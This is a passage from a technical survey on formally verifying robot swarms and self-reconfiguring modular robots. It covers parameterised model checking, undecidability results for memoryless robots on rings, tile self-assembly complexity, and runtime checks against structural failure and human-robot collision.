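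Their method works because almost everything that can happen in a large swarm does happen. If each of eight robots flips a coin to go left or right, the chance that at least one goes each way is 1 − 2(½)⁸, or about 0.992. The abstract model therefore assumes that every possible action occurs at every step. It tracks m robots for the permitted number of steps and gives a probability, y, that the property holds. Let x be the required probability:

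- If y > x, the property is emergent.
- If y < x, it is not.
- If y = x, an ordinary check of a swarm of m robots decides.

To find a threshold, Lomuscio and Pirovano calculate the probability P(M) that M robots together follow every possible path. M is large enough if y × P(M) > x. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get at least one of each coupon.

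The time limit is essential because, over an unlimited period, even an enormous swarm will eventually have a step in which every coin comes up heads. With the limit, the procedure is sound and complete, although the threshold may again be higher than necessary.

Lomuscio and Pirovano tested it on robots that explore a grid by leaving marks, as ants might. Each robot adds one to a counter on its square, reads the counters on the four neighboring squares and moves to the square with the lowest count, breaking ties at random. The property to be verified was that the robots visit every square within a given number of steps.

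| Grid | Steps allowed | Robots for 25% probability | Robots for 50% | Robots for 99% | Time to find each threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 7 | 16 | 20 | 51 | 2.3 seconds |
| 5×5 | 13 | 70 | 85 | 183 | 81 seconds |
| 10×10 | 31 | not found | not tested | not tested | timed out |

For the 10×10 grid, the tool took 3.9 seconds to show that the property is emergent but could not find a threshold. A user would learn that some number of robots is enough, but not what that number is.

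The step limits are the shortest that any swarm could meet. On the 5×5 grid, the farthest square is four moves from the start. Each move takes three steps and marking the last square takes one more, so covering the grid takes at least 13 steps. The result therefore describes a swarm large enough to reach every square as soon as possible. It is little help in judging whether, for example, ten robots would cover the grid in a reasonable time.

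### Properties without a time limit

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2019), Lomuscio and Pirovano remove the time limit and let robots act one at a time. A scheduler chooses which robot acts, and the method checks an upper bound on the probability of an event across all the choices the scheduler could make. If the bound holds in the abstract model, it holds in every swarm with more than m robots, and an ordinary check covers the swarm of m. If the bound fails, the method gives no answer.

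Their example is a foraging swarm. A resting robot leaves the nest with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. The food may be up to three steps away, and a robot gives up after searching for three steps without finding any. The tool proved that the probability of depositing two units of food within six steps is at most 0.5 for any number of robots.

Only one robot acts at a time in this example, so six steps are six actions by the whole swarm. A thousand real robots working in parallel could take six actions almost immediately, and they should find food faster than ten would. The ceiling is correct for the model but doesn't limit how much food the swarm could collect in a minute.

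The abstract model for this example had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. Lomuscio and Pirovano tried 25 combinations of search time and food distance, and seven exceeded the limit of 150 seconds.

The missing answers matter for self-assembly. If each module leaves the starting group once, moves to its final place and stops for good, any finite group eventually runs out of waiting modules, so the movement has to end. But the abstract model records only that at least one module is waiting, so it allows modules to keep leaving forever while the waiting state stays occupied. The property "movement eventually ends" is therefore true for every size but fails in the abstract model. The proof for TERMES relies on the number of missing blocks going down, and this abstraction discards counts of that kind.

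### Mixed swarms and learned controllers

Lomuscio and Pirovano extend the method to swarms with several types of robot in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022). The procedure returns "true", "false" or, when it cannot determine the answer, "fail".

In one example, robots move together along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have position sensors whose readings can be off by up to two in either direction. Each of these robots stops and sends a signal when its reading is at least 20. The rest have no sensors and stop when they receive a signal.

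Adding robots makes this swarm less reliable. At position 18, which is too early to stop, each sensor has a one-in-five chance of reading 20. If n sensors each take one reading there, the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one sensor and about 79% for seven. Lomuscio and Pirovano found that the probability of a bad stop rises with the number of sensors, and that its maximum in the abstract model is 1. Testing only one or two robots would therefore overstate the reliability of a larger swarm.

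Faults are another extension. Pirovano (2021), in *Parameterised model checking of probabilistic multi-agent systems*, adapts these techniques to robots that may malfunction.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) allows part of the controller to be a neural network. The network turns each agent's observations into a percept, and ordinary program rules determine which actions the agent can take given that percept. Every agent has a copy of the same network. As in the earlier models, an agent can detect which actions occurred but not which agents took them or how many did.

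They tested the method on a game about guarding a colony. An agent loses health when it guards and regains it when it rests, but if nobody guards, every agent loses health. The network determines whether an agent is willing to guard. In a colony of two agents that each start with 2 health and lose 2 in an unguarded round, both die if both rest in the first round.

The method reduces the question about any number of agents to questions about a limited number, which an existing verifier for neural networks can answer. It is sound and complete, but only for properties that concern a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the network no longer changes, so a swarm that kept learning after the check would need to be checked again.

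### Why shapes are harder

The alpha and beta results cover swarms of a million robots on a grid of 25 squares, which is possible only because any number of robots can share a square. In the alpha model, they all start in the same one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method can't handle collision avoidance, because it assumes a finite environment.

Modules in a lattice need separate cells, so a proof about any number of them would need a grid that grows with the collective. Each module would then have more possible positions, and there would be no single finite template. The copying argument also fails, because an extra module can't follow another through the same cells at the same time. It has to occupy other cells, where it may block a route or change what its neighbors do.

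The abstract model allows several modules to occupy the same cell, which solid modules cannot do. When a module leaves a cell, the model therefore also allows the cell to stay occupied, as though another module had been there too. In the model, a shape could move away and leave a complete copy of itself behind. The method would still be sound, but false alarms could easily make it useless. The model can also grow exponentially with the number of states in the template. Even if a module's only state is its position on a 5×5 grid, there are more than 33 million possible sets of occupied cells.

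The methods are better suited to tasks in which position doesn't matter, such as agreeing on what to build. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, verified a voting rule for robots that must choose between two sites, one twice as good as the other. Each robot repeatedly adopts the majority opinion among 25 others, and robots that prefer the better site spend longer promoting it. The abstract model records what share of the swarm is in each state. The whole check took about five seconds and concluded that any sufficiently large swarm agrees on the better site. (This can't be true from every start that the model allows. If all the robots begin by preferring the worse site, the voting rule never introduces the other opinion.)

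The result also assumes that each robot's neighbors are a fresh random sample of the swarm at every step, but modules in a structure keep the same neighbors until something moves. Suppose four modules in a row hold the opinions A, A, B, B, and each adopts the majority opinion among itself and its immediate neighbors, keeping its own if there is a tie. No module ever changes its opinion, so the row never agrees. Hillah and colleagues suggested a majority vote to help modules choose the same way of moving, but the swarm result does not show that a vote among neighbors would work.

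Newer theory relaxes some of the limits on what each participant can store. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* covers participants that compare and copy values from an infinite range. Coordinates on an unlimited grid are such values, but modules also need to do arithmetic with them and avoid occupying the same position.

The proofs for TERMES and for the hexagon of amoebots cover any number of robots and keep the geometry, but people had to design each proof around a particular algorithm. Automatic methods that keep the geometry tend to work only up to a maximum number of robots. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each robot calculates the region it could soon reach and checks it against the regions of all the others every half second. In theory, the onboard computer could do this for at most 3,968 robots,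 and at that scale the robots would also need a communication protocol that gives each one its own time to broadcast.

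## Questions no general method can decide, or decide quickly

The automatic methods for collectives of any size cover narrow classes of models, and some occasionally give no answer. Better software can't remove all these gaps. A question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in finite time for every possible input, which here usually means every possible set of rules. A question is *computationally hard* if programs can answer it, but the time every known program takes on the worst inputs grows exponentially with input size.

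To find out whether a set of rules can ever cause a collision on a ring of any size, a program can check rings of three places, then four, and so on, because each ring has finitely many configurations. The program will eventually find a collision if some ring permits one, but otherwise it will run forever without ruling out a collision on a larger ring. If the question is undecidable, no program can reliably identify every collision-free set of rules.

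### How robots can imitate a computer

The best-known undecidable question is the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always answer it. Someone could then write a second program that runs H on a copy of itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist.

The problem is undecidable even for a computer as simple as a *two-counter machine*, which has a list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or subtracts one from it. If the counter is already at zero, a subtract instruction leaves it unchanged and sends the machine to a different next step.

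In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues describe how a group of simple processes can imitate such a machine. One robot, the controller, keeps track of the current instruction, and the other n robots store the counters between them. For example, each of the n robots could hold an on/off mark for each counter, and a counter's value would be the number of its marks that are on. In n steps a counter can't rise above n, so n + 1 robots are enough to imitate n steps.

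We can add a rule that the controller lets go of its neighbors if it reaches the "halt" instruction. Then some collective will break apart if the machine halts, and none will if it doesn't. So a program that could decide, for every set of rules, whether any collective, whatever its size, ever breaks apart would solve the halting problem.

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved the classic theorem that verifying networks of every size at once is undecidable in general. A small change to a system can determine whether this problem is decidable. For robots passing a single token around a ring, Bloem and colleagues report a cutoff of between two and five robots, depending on the property, when the token carries no information. The problem becomes undecidable if the token can carry a value.

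### Memoryless robots on a ring

These imitations rely on robots that store information and exchange messages. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) showed that robots with no memory or communication can also imitate a computer, because their positions can encode the numbers.

In their model, a fixed number of identical robots move on a ring of any size, with no shared sense of direction. Each robot sees the distances between all the robots, and a formula of simple arithmetic on those distances determines its move. Because the robots see the whole ring, their rules are less local than those of most modules. They can start in any configuration that isn't already bad.

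Sangnier and colleagues asked whether a program can decide safety and reachability for any such set of rules. Safety means that the robots never enter a bad configuration, such as one with a collision. Reachability means that the robots can get to a goal configuration from every start.

| Scheduler | Safety | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synchronous | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Semi-synchronous | Decidable | Undecidable |
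| Asynchronous | Undecidable in general, decidable for a restricted class | Undecidable |

The proof for asynchronous safety uses 42 robots. Thirty-three of them form six blocks of three to eight robots each, which serve as landmarks. Five more store the two counters, the current instruction and two working copies as distances from a landmark. Two more track the stages of each step. The last two, called G and D here, have one empty place between them.

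G's rule lets it step into the gap only when the other robots represent the start of the computation, and D's only when they represent a halted machine. In the dangerous run, G looks at the start and computes its move, but waits while the other robots carry out the computation. If the machine halts, D looks and steps into the gap, and then G makes its outdated move and lands on D. If the machine never halts, D never moves and nothing collides. Deciding whether these robots can collide is therefore as hard as deciding whether the machine halts.

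The collision on the ring of ten places needed delays of only a few steps, but here the delay has to last as long as the computation. No program can calculate, in every case, an upper limit on how long that will be.

For reachability, the robots simulate a three-counter machine. The proof relies on another undecidable question, whether such a machine can run forever while its counters stay below some limit. This construction doesn't need a delayed move, so the result holds under all three schedulers.

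### Why safety is easier when robots act in step

If a synchronous run ends in a collision, the configuration just before it was collision-free, so the robots could have started there. Checking single steps from every collision-free configuration is therefore enough. The rules are safe only if "no two robots have collided" is an invariant with no other conditions assumed.

Sangnier and colleagues write this check as one arithmetic formula with the ring size as an unknown. A solver either finds a ring and positions from which one step causes a collision, or proves that none exist. The argument fails under the asynchronous scheduler because a robot may have a pending move just before the collision, and no run starts with pending moves.

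The argument also fails if the designer specifies the starting configuration, because the robots might never reach the configuration that comes just before the collision. Sangnier and colleagues say that both safety and reachability are then undecidable under every scheduler. This limitation matters because construction robots usually start from a known arrangement. A designer can still check the rules for all starts. If they pass, they are safe from the intended start, but a failure may be a false alarm.

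### Rules that move one robot at a time

Sangnier and colleagues call a set of rules *uniquely sequentializable* if, in every configuration, the rules give a move to at most one robot. Asynchronous safety is decidable for this class.

The restriction makes delays harmless because, when only one robot has a move, the others stay where they are until it acts, and its snapshot can't go out of date. The robots can therefore reach the same configurations under all three schedulers, and the single-step check covers all three.

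The three squares from earlier illustrate the idea, although they aren't on a ring. The original rule would not qualify because it gives a move to both outer modules. The improved rule uses a shared sense of left and right to give a move to only one. Like the original rule, the three-robot patrol on the ring would not qualify, because both end robots step outward when all three are side by side.

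A designer can also use a program to decide whether a set of rules belongs to this class on rings of every size. But if only one robot can move at a time, adding robots does little to speed up the work.

Sangnier and colleagues tried their method on published patrol algorithms, using the Z3 solver. For synchronous robots, they proved that a three-robot algorithm is free of collisions on every ring with more than ten places. They also checked an algorithm for crowded rings, which have only five more places than robots. It was safe for 6 robots but had errors for 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12. The algorithm's designers had already said that it didn't work for 5, but the other errors were new. For 11 robots, they stopped the solver after ten minutes without an answer.

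### Tiles that assemble themselves

Researchers have studied verification in great detail for *tile self-assembly*, in which passive square tiles join when the labels on their edges match. The tiles have no programs, so these labels serve as the local rules. Chemists have built such tiles from DNA.

Cannon, Demaine and colleagues describe the two main models in *Two Hands Are Better Than One (up to constant factors)* (2012). Each tile edge has a *glue* of a certain strength. In the seeded model, growth starts from one tile, and others attach one at a time. A tile sticks if the strengths of its matching glues add up to at least a threshold called the *temperature*. At temperature 2, a tile may need two weak glues to match at once, so it can act as a step in a calculation. Two of its edges match the inputs, and the other two pass the result to the next tiles.

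An *assembly* specifies which type of tile is in each position, whereas a *shape* specifies only which positions are full. In the seeded model, a program can quickly check whether a set of tiles always produces one given assembly. For each position in the target, the program grows as much of the target as possible while leaving that position empty, then tests whether a wrong tile would stick there. Extra neighbors never weaken a bond, so this test finds any wrong tile that could ever attach there. The program must also check that the target can form and that nothing can attach to its outside. Cannon and colleagues give a running time proportional to a² + at for a target of a tiles and t tile types.

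Checking that the tiles always produce one given shape is much harder, even though a shape is a looser requirement. Many different assemblies can have the same outline, so a tile that differs from the expected one is no longer an error. The program has to follow what happens after each difference, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. The problem is *coNP-complete*, which means that anyone who finds a failure can demonstrate it quickly, but no known method can quickly find failures or rule them out in every case.

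### When assemblies can join each other

Real tiles float in a liquid, where pieces made of many tiles can meet and stick together. In the *two-handed* model, any two assemblies can join if their glues are strong enough and they don't overlap. *Unique Assembly Verification in Two-Handed Self-Assembly* (Caballero, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proved that even checking whether a system produces only one given assembly is coNP-complete in this model at temperature 2. Cannon and colleagues had proved this for tiles that can also stack in a third dimension, but the flat case had been open since 2013.

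Caballero and colleagues call an assembly *rogue* if the tiles can produce it but it is neither the target nor part of it. They show that if a rogue assembly can form, either some single tile doesn't belong in the target, or two pieces of the target can join to form a rogue assembly. That narrows the search, but a large target can contain exponentially many pieces. To prove that checking for rogue assemblies is hard, they convert logical formulas into sets of tiles. A rogue assembly can form only if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, and finding such an assignment is a standard hard problem.

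Checking for a given shape is harder still. The evidence of failure would be a finished assembly with the wrong shape, but confirming that it is finished requires showing that no other assembly can attach to it, which is itself a hard problem. Schweller, Winslow and Wylie (2017) proved in *Verification in Staged Tile Self-Assembly* that shape checking is complete for coNPᴺᴾ, a class that covers problems with this extra layer of difficulty.

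They also studied *staged* assembly, in which people grow pieces in separate containers and then mix them. The difficulty there rises to PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time.

| How the tiles join | Checking for one assembly | Checking for one shape |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, onto a seed | Fast | coNP-complete |
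| Any two assemblies can join | coNP-complete | coNPᴺᴾ-complete |
| In several stages | PSPACE-complete | Conjectured to be PSPACE-complete |

Cannon and colleagues proved that no program can always tell whether a given assembly in the two-handed model at temperature 2 is finished, because the pieces that might attach to it can be arbitrarily large. Shape checking avoids this problem because any assembly larger than the target is already a failure.

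Targets are easier to check if their bonds form a tree, with no closed loops. For these targets, Caballero and colleagues give a method for two-handed assembly whose running time grows with the fifth power of the number of tiles. Doubling that number could make the check 32 times slower, which is still far better than exponential growth. A designer could choose glues so that the bonds form a tree, though the structure might be weaker because breaking any one bond would split it.

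### Modules that rearrange themselves

Similar limits apply to modules that move. In *Motion planning for metamorphic systems*, Dumitrescu, Suzuki and Yamashita (2004) studied rectangular modules on a grid. They proved that a program can decide whether a given set of motion rules always keeps the modules connected, and whether the modules can get from one given configuration to another.

Dumitrescu and colleagues showed that if each module has an internal state, no program can decide, for every set of rules, whether some straight chain of a certain uniform type will lead to a disconnected configuration. A longer chain has more internal states in total, which gives it the growing memory that a computer needs. For the three squares, however, a proof of a few sentences showed that the modules never disconnect.

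Some kinds of module can rearrange themselves from any connected configuration into any other of the same size, so the designer doesn't need to check whether such a target is reachable. Dumitrescu and Pach, in *Pushing Squares Around*, proved this for squares that slide and go around corners, staying connected throughout. Kumar, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Sublinear-Time Reconfiguration of Programmable Matter with Joint Movements*, proved the same for amoebots that can push and pull whole sections of the structure. For n amoebots, the number of rounds needed grows no faster than √n log n.

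Such results can have small exceptions. *Reconfiguration-Complete Motion Primitives with Constructive Planning for Deformable Planar Modular Robots* (2026) gives a set of moves that connects all configurations of seven or more modules except straight lines. No permitted move leads into or out of a straight line.

Reachability is harder to decide when modules can only pivot around each other's corners. *Input-Sensitive Reconfiguration of Sliding Cubes* (2025) reports that in the versions of this pivoting model where some targets are unreachable, deciding whether a particular target is reachable is PSPACE-complete. Kostitsyna and Liedtke describe two ways to avoid this problem. Designers can exclude configurations that contain any of three local patterns, or they can add five helper modules, which make every target reachable. With either method, the number of moves grows at most with the square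 of the number of modules.

Even if every target is reachable, finding the best route can be hard. Kostitsyna and Liedtke note that finding the fewest moves for sliding squares is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. *Efficient Reconfiguration of Tile Arrangements by a Single Active Robot* (2025) proves a similar result for one robot that carries tiles. In most versions of the problem, the proof places a small rearrangement task at every point of a grid. The best plan then has to visit each point exactly once, and finding such a route is a well-known hard problem.

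A robot that doesn't need the plan with the fewest steps can build a target shape with very little memory and sensing. Friemel, Liedtke and Scheffer (2025), in *Tile Reconfiguration by a Finite Automaton*, give rules for a robot with a fixed amount of memory that sees only neighboring positions and can recognize which of them belong to the target. If the target has no holes and the tiles already in place are connected, the robot always completes the target. The number of steps is at most proportional to mn, where n is the number of tiles and m is the number out of place.

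### What designers can still prove

The undecidability theorems show that no program can decide the question for every set of rules in a broad class. People can still prove that one particular set works, as they did for TERMES and the amoebot hexagon. An engineer would also have little reason to build the 42-robot system, whose rules exist only to imitate a computer. Sangnier and colleagues think their proof would probably work with fewer robots, but it gives no reason to think that a typical patrol algorithm is impossible to analyze.

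Undecidability also requires an unbounded quantity, such as the size of the ring or the number of modules. For a fixed number of robots with finite memories on a fixed grid, a model checker can in principle settle the question, though state explosion may make that impractical.

The hardness results describe the worst inputs, and ordinary designs may be much easier. Z3 usually found errors in the crowded-ring algorithm quickly but took much longer on correct versions. A fast search for errors is useful during design even if the final proof is slow.

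Designers can also restrict the rules before searching for good ones. Sangnier and colleagues point to an existing program that generates rules for a given number of robots and a given ring, considering only those that move one robot at a time. They suggest checking whether each candidate still moves only one robot at a time on rings of every size. If it does, a solver can check its safety under all three schedulers. The method doesn't cover liveness, so someone still has to prove separately that the robots visit every place again and again.

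## Checking for danger while the structure is changing

No program can decide in advance, for every possible set of rules, whether that set is safe. Checking one planned step of one structure is much easier because the starting configuration is already known. *Runtime monitoring* means checking a property while the system operates, and it can also cover dangers that most of the proofs leave out, such as those caused by gravity.

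*Autonomous model-based assessment of mechanical failures of reconfigurable modular robots* (Hołobut, Bordas and Lengiewicz) describes earlier reconfiguration methods, including Stoy's, as purely geometric. They ensure that each module has room to move and that the structure stays connected, but not that the connections are strong enough. That is fine for robots that are weightless or lie flat on the ground. Any other structure can meet every geometric requirement and still snap or fall over, and the damage is generally irreversible.

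### A safe start and a safe finish are not enough

Blinky Blocks, the cubes that people plug together by hand, are 40 millimeters wide and weigh about 0.6 newtons each. Piranda, Chodkiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed prediction of unsafe reconfiguration scenarios of modular robotic Programmable Matter*, measured how many blocks the magnets can hold in a hanging chain. The magnets on a block's side hold 14.97 newtons, the weight of about 25 blocks. They hold far fewer in a horizontal arm, because the arm acts as a lever that pries the first connection open. A connection is safe if

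F > 2M/L + T

F is the strength of the connection, M is the torque bending it, L is the width of a block, and T is the force pulling it straight apart. For a horizontal arm of n blocks that each weigh w, the right-hand side equals n²w. The load on the first connection is 9.6 newtons with four blocks and 14.975 newtons with five, which is just over the limit.

Suppose these blocks could crawl. A four-block arm sticks out from a block fixed to a wall, and a spare module crawls along the top of the arm, around the tip and back underneath.

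| Position of the spare module | Load on the arm's first connection |
|---|---|
| On top of the fixed block (start) | 9.6 newtons |
| On top of the fourth block | 13.8 newtons |
| At the tip | 15.0 newtons |
| Under the second block (finish) | 11.4 newtons |

The arm may break while the module is at the tip, even though the structure is connected throughout and safe at the start and finish. Two modules can also break the arm together when neither would alone. A module on top of the third block is safe by itself, as is one on top of the fourth, but together they raise the load to 16.8 newtons.

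Balance can fail in the same way. Suppose a tower is five blocks high and one block wide, and an arm grows eastward from its top block. With two blocks in the arm, the center of mass is 0.43 block widths east of the middle of the base, which is still above the base. A third block moves it to 0.75, beyond the edge of the base at 0.5, and the tower falls.

Piranda and colleagues divide a reconfiguration step into three stages, which are releasing connections, moving the freed modules and making new connections. They would permit a step only if the structure is safe after each stage. Their experiments cover a simpler case, in which a person attaches new blocks to an existing structure.

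### How the modules predict a break or a fall

The blocks do the calculation themselves. Each block exchanges messages only with its direct neighbors and needs no model of the whole structure. It stores its mass, its position in a shared coordinate system, and the stiffness and strength of its connections. If the plan adds a new block next to an existing one, the existing block also does the new block's share of the calculation, as if the new block were already there.

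First, the blocks set up a route for collecting results. A person chooses a block near the middle as the root. The root sends a message to its neighbors, which pass it on, and each block's parent is the neighbor whose message arrives first. This produces a tree that reaches every block.

For a rigid structure on flat ground, the balance test is quick. Starting at the ends of the branches, each block computes two totals for its part of the tree, the sum of the masses and the sum of each mass multiplied by its position, and passes them to its parent. The root divides the second total by the first to get the center of mass and sends the result back down the tree. Each corner that rests on the ground prevents the structure from tipping in any direction within 90 degrees of the line from the center of mass to that corner. The structure is stable if the corners together prevent tipping in every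 direction. In the falling tower, all four corners are west of the center of mass, so none of them prevents a fall to the east.

The overload test needs a mechanical model. It treats each block as a point that can shift along three axes and rotate about three axes, and each connection as an elastic beam between two points. The ground can push a block up but can't hold it down. For every block p, the forces from the beams have to balance gravity:

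Σ (A u_p + B u_q) = F_p

The sum runs over p's neighbors q. The lists u_p and u_q each contain one block's six shifts and rotations, the matrices A and B describe the stiffness of the beam between the two blocks, and F_p is p's weight.

The blocks solve these equations by repeated correction, a method called *weighted Jacobi iteration*:

1. The root tells every block how many rounds to run, and every block starts with all six numbers at zero.
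2. Each block sends its six numbers to its neighbors and waits for theirs.
3. For each of its own numbers, it calculates the value that would balance the forces if all the other numbers stayed the same.
4. It moves each number two-thirds of the way to that value, and the next round begins.

After the last round, each block calculates the load on its connections and applies the strength test. The root collects the results. A block with an overloaded connection blinks red, and the root blinks purple if the structure would lose its balance.

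On uneven ground, the blocks also use this model to test balance. They work out which ground corners would still carry weight, and the structure passes if at least three of those corners are not in a line. Piranda and colleagues warn that this version may give a wrong answer in difficult cases, some of which have no unique solution.

### How accurate and how fast the predictions are

Piranda and colleagues tested six structures of 8 to 29 blocks, three for balance and three for overload. For each, they made an addition that should be safe and then one that should cause a failure. Physical experiments confirmed the predictions for five structures. For the sixth, the blocks correctly predicted a break but expected it in the pillars, and the structure broke elsewhere. Piranda and colleagues suggest that the model may be too simple, or that the strength test should also account for twisting.

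These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose the number of rounds by hand for each structure. They looked for a low number that still gave correct predictions, which requires knowing the correct answer. A robot working alone would not know that answer, and running too few rounds could make a dangerous step look safe.

The number of rounds also grows quickly as a chain of modules gets longer. In each round, information about a weight travels only one module further, and corrections pass up and down the chain many times before they settle. For a chain of three modules hanging from a fixed support, it takes about 50 rounds to calculate the sag to within 1%. For a chain of six, it takes about 200. In general, doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the number of rounds, and Piranda and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated arms. Each round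 took the physical blocks about 110 milliseconds, so 200 rounds would take about 22 seconds.

Hołobut and colleagues use a faster method called *conjugate gradient*, in which the modules also collect totals from the whole structure each round and use them to make better corrections. They simulated structures of up to 20,212 modules, and for the bigger ones, the computing time grew no faster than the number of modules. They still consider the method too slow for large systems, and they didn't test it on hardware.

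It also checks only for overload. Piranda, Chodkiewicz and colleagues note in a 2022 summary, *Modular Robots as Distributed Computers of Their Own Mechanical State*, that the faster method has difficulty with contact between the robot and the ground, which the balance test depends on.

### Faults that no single module can detect

Some dangerous conditions don't involve forces but still depend on several modules at once. Any one module can safely leave the square ring of eight described earlier, but if the middle modules of the north and south sides leave at the same time, the ring splits into two groups of three. No module touches both departing modules, so none can detect the problem from its own state and its neighbors' states.

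DeRosa, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *Distributed Watchpoints*, created a language for describing such conditions and a way for the modules to detect them while the program runs. A *watchpoint*, in ordinary programming, is a condition that a debugging tool looks out for. Theirs can combine logical, spatial and temporal requirements on several modules. For the ring, a programmer could specify the following condition:

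- Five modules form a connected chain.
- The first and the last are both preparing to leave.
- Their preparations overlap in time.

Modules can find a match by passing a partial match from one to the next. The north module sends its neighbors a message that it is preparing to leave. The northeast module adds itself to the chain and forwards the message, and the east and southeast modules do the same. The match is complete when the message reaches the south module, which is also preparing to leave.

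This condition would also cause false alarms, because two modules can safely leave a solid block while a chain of five connects them. A more precise condition would need to describe more of the structure, which takes more messages.

DeRosa and colleagues designed watchpoints for debugging, where learning about a fault is useful even after it has happened. A year later, *Programming modular robots with locally distributed predicates* (DeRosa, Goldstein and colleagues, 2008) presented a language in which a match triggers an action. In the ring, the action could cancel one of the departures. The message takes four steps to get from north to south, so this works only if the modules wait at least that long before letting go.

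### How Kilobots monitor each other

Kilobots have no sensor that shows whether they are actually moving, so a stalled robot can't detect by itself that it has stalled. If another robot pushes one that has already stopped, the stopped robot's stored coordinates become wrong, and robots that use it as a reference point miscalculate their own positions.

Both faults affect the distances between neighbors. If a robot is running its motors but its distances to parked robots stay the same, it is probably stuck. If a parked robot's distances to several parked neighbors change at once, something has probably pushed it. If only one distance changes, that neighbor is more likely to have moved. The readings are noisy, so small changes mean little.

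The designers call this *cooperative monitoring*. A stuck robot can restart its motors or signal the others to go around it, and a displaced robot can recalculate its position.

Unlike the mechanical prediction, this method detects a fault only after it occurs. That is acceptable for Kilobots because a displaced robot on a table can usually recover, whereas a broken arm can't reattach itself.

### An arm that checks every motion

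In *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification* (2019), Althoff, Giusti and colleagues apply runtime checking to robot arms that people assemble from modules. The arms don't rearrange themselves, but each new assembly is effectively a new robot, and checking every possible assembly in advance would be impractical.

Each module stores a description of its own shape, mass and joints. After assembly, a central computer reads these descriptions, combines them into a model of the whole arm and generates a controller from it. In experiments, the arms performed equally well after reassembly. They also followed their planned motions more accurately than with a standard controller that doesn't use such a model.

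The arm must never be moving when it touches a person. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the computer calculates every place the person's body could reach before the arm stops. Suppose a hand is 50 centimeters from the arm and can move at up to 2 meters per second. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand can travel up to 40 centimeters in that time. If the arm moves 5 centimeters toward the hand while stopping, at least 5 centimeters remain between them, so the motion is safe. If the hand started only 40 centimeters away, the motion would be unsafe because the hand could reach the arm before it stopped.

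Before the arm moves from rest, the computer plans a short motion followed by a stop, and the arm begins only if both are safe. While the arm carries out that motion, the computer plans and checks the next one, with a new stop at the end. If the check succeeds in time, the arm continues to the next motion. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the computer has already checked.

This is a proof by induction, with the invariant "the arm has a checked way to stop". The first check establishes the invariant, and the arm accepts a new piece of motion only if the invariant still holds. After the arm starts to stop, it can speed up again as soon as the computer finds a safe way to do so.

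Althoff and colleagues found it practical to repeat the check 500 times per second. They use two models of the human arm, which typically take about 124 and 4 microseconds, excluding sensing and communication. Each model is meant to cover every possible movement, so passing the check with either one is enough.

In a study, 30 people assembled a jigsaw puzzle with pieces they had to fetch from the robot's workspace. For some, the robot checked its own motions. For the others, it followed a common industrial practice and stopped whenever a person entered a fixed zone. The robot that checked its motions spent 36% less time idle, and both groups finished equally quickly.

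The study is good evidence that the check saves time, but 30 people are far too few to reveal a rare collision. The case for safety depends on the proof and on the assumed limits of human movement. Althoff and colleagues tested those limits against a public database of recorded movements, and the predicted regions contained every movement they tested. When they halved the maximum speed and acceleration, some movements fell outside the regions, so the original limits weren't far higher than necessary. They left out sports, dance and acrobatics, which factories forbid, and didn't consider children.

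### When the check is late, lost or wrong

A late answer is harmless to the arm, because the arm treats it as a refusal and stops. Delay is a bigger problem for the mechanical prediction, because if the blocks need 22 seconds to approve a step, another module may move in that time and make the prediction out of date. The two modules on top of the arm could each get approval separately and then overload the arm together. Modules therefore have to stay still during the calculation, or the calculation has to include every move that might happen at the same time.

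Lost messages are dangerous if the robots take silence to mean that the structure is sound. A watchpoint raises an alarm when it finds a fault, so losing that message can make a faulty structure look healthy. A system that requires permission for every step will wait if a message is lost. In the mechanical prediction, each block waits for its neighbors' numbers before it starts the next round, so one lost message can halt the whole calculation, but the robot remains safe if it doesn't move without an answer.

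Messages may also be most likely to fail when the structure is under strain, which is when they matter most. The sixth structure that Piranda and colleagues tested bent enough under its own weight to separate some electrical contacts, although the magnets still held. The researchers had to add supports so that the blocks could finish the calculation.

A faulty monitor is harder to guard against. If the arm's planning computer breaks down, the arm carries out its stored stop. But if the computer wrongly approves a dangerous motion, the arm carries out that motion instead of stopping. The two models of the human arm offer little protection from such mistakes, since an error in either one could lead the computer to approve a bad motion. Requiring both to agree would catch more errors but stop the arm more often. Althoff and colleagues suggest using a theorem prover to verify the checking software.

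A fallback also has to be safe in the situation where the robot uses it. Standing still is safe for the assembled arm because the safety property permits contact with an arm at rest, but it isn't always safe for a changing structure. If the crawling module stops at the tip of the four-block arm, the overload continues. Going back to the top of the fourth block would reduce the load, but a module that has lost power can't move.

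In *Fault-Tolerance Mechanism for Self-Reconfiguration of Modular Robots*, Bassil, Tannoury and colleagues write that broken connections, power loss and incomplete motions are likely during reconfiguration, but that existing work assumes modules without faults. A cautious planner would therefore check every position where a module could get stuck, including partway through a move, and approve the move only if the structure could remain indefinitely with the module stuck in any of them.

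This rule would keep the spare module away from the tip, but the module might then never reach its destination under the arm. The planner would have to find another route or add a temporary support.

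## What simulation and physical trials show

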